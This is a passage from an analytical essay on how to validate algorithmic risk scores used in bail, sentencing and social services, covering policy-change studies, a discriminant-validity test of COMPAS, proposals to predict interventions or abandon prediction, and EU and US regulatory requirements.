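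The Dane County researchers also examined whether the score helped judges to be strict with the right people. They distinguished defendants who would commit a new crime only if released from those who would commit one either way and those who would not commit one in either case. Nobody can observe which group a defendant is in, because we see only what the defendant does under the decision the judge made. Methods for estimating the groups usually assume that detention never causes the outcome it is supposed to prevent. This assumption rules out people like Tyler, the defendant in Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's example, whom prison made dangerous.

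### Changing the rule or the decision

Where nobody has run an experiment, a change in the law can provide a weaker substitute. Kentucky already had a pretrial risk score when, in June 2011, a new law required judges to consider it and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without a cash bond unless the judge gave a reason not to. Albright, whose study Liu and colleagues summarise, compared cases from 2009 to 2013. Judges became more lenient overall, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same risk level. The increase in release without a cash bond was still 25% smaller for Black defendants after accounting for differences between judges.

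After the law, the same score led to different treatment depending on race. If researchers later found that it predicted rearrest differently for the two groups, judges' use of the score could be part of the reason. Researchers can check for this by comparing the score's accuracy before and after judges began to rely on it. If the accuracy hardly changes, judges' reliance on the score probably did not create that accuracy.

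Other things also change when a law takes effect. Suppose the rearrest rate among defendants with a high score rises from 20% to 26% after a new law, and from 20% to 23% among similar defendants the law doesn't cover. The law may have caused the 3-point difference between these rises. This assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. States often adopt risk scores as part of wider bail reforms or after voters elect new prosecutors, which makes the assumption hard to defend.

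Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose making a separate forecast for each possible decision. These forecasts can also help test whether the decision creates the risk, and they stay more accurate than a single forecast when practice changes. If people reoffend at 50% after prison and 30% on probation, and courts imprison half of them, a single forecast of 40% fits the data. When courts cut imprisonment to 10%, the true rate falls to 32% and the single forecast is 8 points too high, but the two separate forecasts are still right. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, use the phrase "zombie predictions" for forecasts that overestimate risk because they don't account for recent reforms.

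Liu and colleagues list what a researcher must assume to estimate such forecasts from old records. One person's outcome must not depend on what happened to anyone else. People of every kind must have had some chance of each decision. And among people who look alike in the records, the decision must have been unrelated to how they would have turned out. A judge who notices something in court that the file leaves out breaks the last condition, and the records alone can't reveal this. Researchers can calculate how strong the effect of missing information would have to be to overturn their result, but this often leaves a wide range of possible risks.

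### Testing what the score measures

None of these experiments can show whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Even a score that judges never see could predict very well where police patrol rather than how dangerous a person is. To rule that out, researchers need the kind of construct validity tests that Cronbach and Meehl introduced.

A convergent test checks whether a score agrees with several signs of the same property. Liu and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation with more than one proxy, such as rearrest and failure to appear in court. Agreement is stronger evidence when the proxies could be wrong for different reasons. Arrest, charge and conviction all start with the police, so a score that predicts all three may just predict police attention. Self-reported offending does not depend on the police, but it costs more to collect, and people may lie or object to the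 intrusion.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns the discriminant test into a formal procedure. The researcher names an outcome that the score should predict and one that it should not be a measure of, such as race. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Using a separate sample, convert the score into the best-fitting probability of each outcome.
2. Calculate how far each person's two probabilities were from what was true of that person.
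3. Subtract one error from the other for each person.
4. Test whether the errors for the intended outcome tend to be smaller.

The researcher starts by assuming that the score predicts the wrong outcome at least as well as the right one, and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong evidence against it. A score that passes this test would probably have failed it if it measured the wrong thing. If a score fails, it may be measuring the wrong thing, or there may have been too few cases to tell.

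Coston applied the test to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, using rearrest within two years as the intended outcome. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the characteristic scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

| What the score might predict | AUC | p-value of the test against rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest within two years | 0.702 | – |
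| Being under 25 | 0.690 | About 1 |
| Being Black | 0.679 | 0.0255 |

Because there were two tests, the smaller p-value had to be at most 0.025. COMPAS narrowly missed passing for race and was far from passing for age. Coston treats both results as inconclusive, but they leave open the possibility that COMPAS mostly picks out young defendants.

The result for age is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test uses squared error, which tends to be lower for rarer characteristics. Suppose 45% of defendants are rearrested and 20% are under 25. A useless score, which predicts the average rate for everyone, has a squared error of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 for rearrest and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for age. To get its error for rearrest below 0.16, a tool would have to remove more than a third of the useless score's error, and the Virginia score explained less than 2% of the variation in reoffending.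 The real case is probably similar, since only 31% of even the riskiest quarter of Broward defendants were under 25. A fairer test would measure the share of the avoidable error that a score removes for each outcome. The AUC figures don't depend on how common a characteristic is, and they show that COMPAS separates young from old almost as well as it separates people who are rearrested from people who are not.

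The same caution applies to Coston's other example, a model that uses test scores and college grades to predict first-year grades at law school. The model passed the test for gender but not for race, and for 91% of people, race was the outcome it predicted best. But 93% of the people in the data were white, so giving everyone the same high probability of being white would have done about as well. The AUC is more worrying, at 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

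A discriminant test covers only the alternatives that researchers choose to test. COMPAS could pass the test for both age and race and still predict arrest better than it predicts crime. Coston's data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the scores to make decisions about them too.

### Better validation

People who think accuracy isn't enough disagree about what should follow. Some would keep predicting but demand better evidence. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want any institution that relies on a score to state exactly what it claims about a person and what supports that claim. Their example is software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and the software agreed well with ophthalmologists.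 This evidence supports using the software to detect the disease, but not yet to decide on treatment in a particular clinic.

Arrest records offer no such support for claims about dangerousness. If police arrest 18% of a group, it may be that 30% offended and police caught 60% of them, or that 45% offended and police caught 40%. Both accounts fit the records exactly, and ten times as many records would not help to decide between them. Mukundan and colleagues show that whenever two explanations imply the same observations, only a new kind of evidence or a justified assumption can separate them. They recommend asking whether a decision would be right under every remaining explanation. A court that releases anyone with a risk below 50% would make the same decision whether the risk was 30% or 45%, but if its threshold were 35%, it would need to know which figure was correct.

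An objection to this position is that a valid forecast may still do no good. Wisconsin's public schools use an early-warning system that forecasts which students will drop out. An observational study cited by Liu and colleagues found that the system had little or no effect on graduation. The same research found that information about schools and districts could direct help about as well as individual scores. Validation would have shown whether the forecasts were right, but not whether teachers could do anything useful in response.

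### Predicting what would help

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue that courts should ask what would make reoffending less likely instead of who will reoffend. Many risk tools already include problems that officials could address, such as unemployment and drug use. But developers choose these factors because they predict rearrest, and a predictor need not be a cause. In an example that Barabas and colleagues take from Prins and Reich, heavy policing increases both arrests and resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, but a course that made people less resentful would not reduce arrests while the heavy policing continued.

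The people at highest risk may also not be the ones a programme helps most. Suppose a programme with 100 places would lower reoffending from 60% to 57% among high-risk people, and from 40% to 25% among medium-risk people. Giving the places to the high-risk group would prevent 3 people from reoffending, and giving them to the medium-risk group would prevent 15. A similar problem arose in an American scheme that predicted how long unemployed people would claim benefits and sent those with the longest forecasts to compulsory training and job services. Black and colleagues improved the predictions, but found that the length of the forecast was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

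Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to suggest possible causes, and experiments to test them. For example, a randomised trial in Philadelphia found that light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. But they acknowledge that such trials are rare. One large survey found that only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice programmes in the United States used randomised experiments. Prisons lack the resources to run them, and it may be wrong to withhold help from a vulnerable control group.

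Liu and colleagues share the aim but point out that prediction is sometimes enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because umbrellas work and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A large cash grant to people about to become homeless may be similar, if it works for nearly everyone. There can also be moral reasons to help the people in greatest need even if others would benefit more. In data from Cook County, Illinois, supervised release before trial seemed to increase court attendance more, on average, for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants. A court that gave places to the defendants with the largest estimated benefit would therefore tend to favour white defendants.

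A harder problem for Barabas and colleagues is that an experiment doesn't correct flaws in the label. Electronic monitoring, like frequent drug testing, can raise the number of recorded breaches without changing behaviour. Randomising who gets the monitor doesn't help, because being watched more closely is part of the treatment. The trial would need an outcome that officers record equally well in both groups.

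### Giving up on prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They conclude that every such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. In a later version (2024), based on a review of 387 reports, articles and other items, they argue that this way of making decisions fails by the standards used to justify it. Green reaches a similar conclusion about criminal justice, and considers risk assessment a poor way to challenge the central role of imprisonment.

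In 2013 OrgCode released the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that American cities used to decide which homeless people should get housing first. Evaluations suggested that it missed some people's needs and led to worse outcomes for certain groups, and OrgCode announced that cities should phase it out. The cities still had more applicants than homes, and without a tool they might allocate housing by waiting time, luck or a caseworker's judgment, each of which can also be unfair.

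The main difficulty with giving up risk scores is that a judge without one still has to guess who will return to court, and research going back to the 1950s has usually found that statistical predictions match or beat those of experts. Mukundan and colleagues add that interviews and work samples need validation as much as scores do. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the prison risk tool RisCanvi, takes no position on whether prisons should exist and accepts that improving the tool reinforces them, but makes the more practical argument that its faults need urgent attention because it is affecting prisoners now.

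Wang and colleagues could answer that a written score repeats one mistake across thousands of cases and makes it look scientific. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, but a weaker reason to return to judges' hunches, which are even harder to test. In practice, the demand for justification by default is similar to the demand for better validation, since a developer who passed the tests described here would have met much of both. The two demands differ most when evidence is missing. Mukundan and colleagues would then allow a narrower use that the existing evidence supports, whereas Wang and colleagues would not allow the system at all until its developer had justified it.

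### What regulators ask for

European law already requires some validation. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them, manage their risks and examine their data for bias. Article 10(2)(d) concerns assumptions about what the data measure and represent, so a developer who uses arrests as a proxy for reoffending has to address that choice. Other articles cover accuracy, robustness, human oversight and information for users. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and cites the scientific limits of such inferences. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but accurate data can still support a bad inference.

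American guidance is more explicit about validity but is voluntary. In its risk framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for evidence before deployment that a system is valid and reliable. Its playbook for the framework distinguishes whether a system measures what it claims to, whether the evidence supports the relationship it relies on, and whether that relationship holds where the system will be used. The institute also discusses proxies for qualities such as honesty and "hireability" there, and recommends recording assumptions and consulting experts in the field.

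Mukundan and colleagues think these rules should also require evidence for the claim that justifies a decision. They propose a document called a Validity Case, which would name the claim, set out the evidence and its limits, and specify in advance what happens if the evidence fails. The institution might have to collect more data, restrict how it uses the score, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. A lender that had tested its score only on applicants it accepted could use the score to manage their loans, but would need further evidence before telling a rejected applicant that she was a bad risk.
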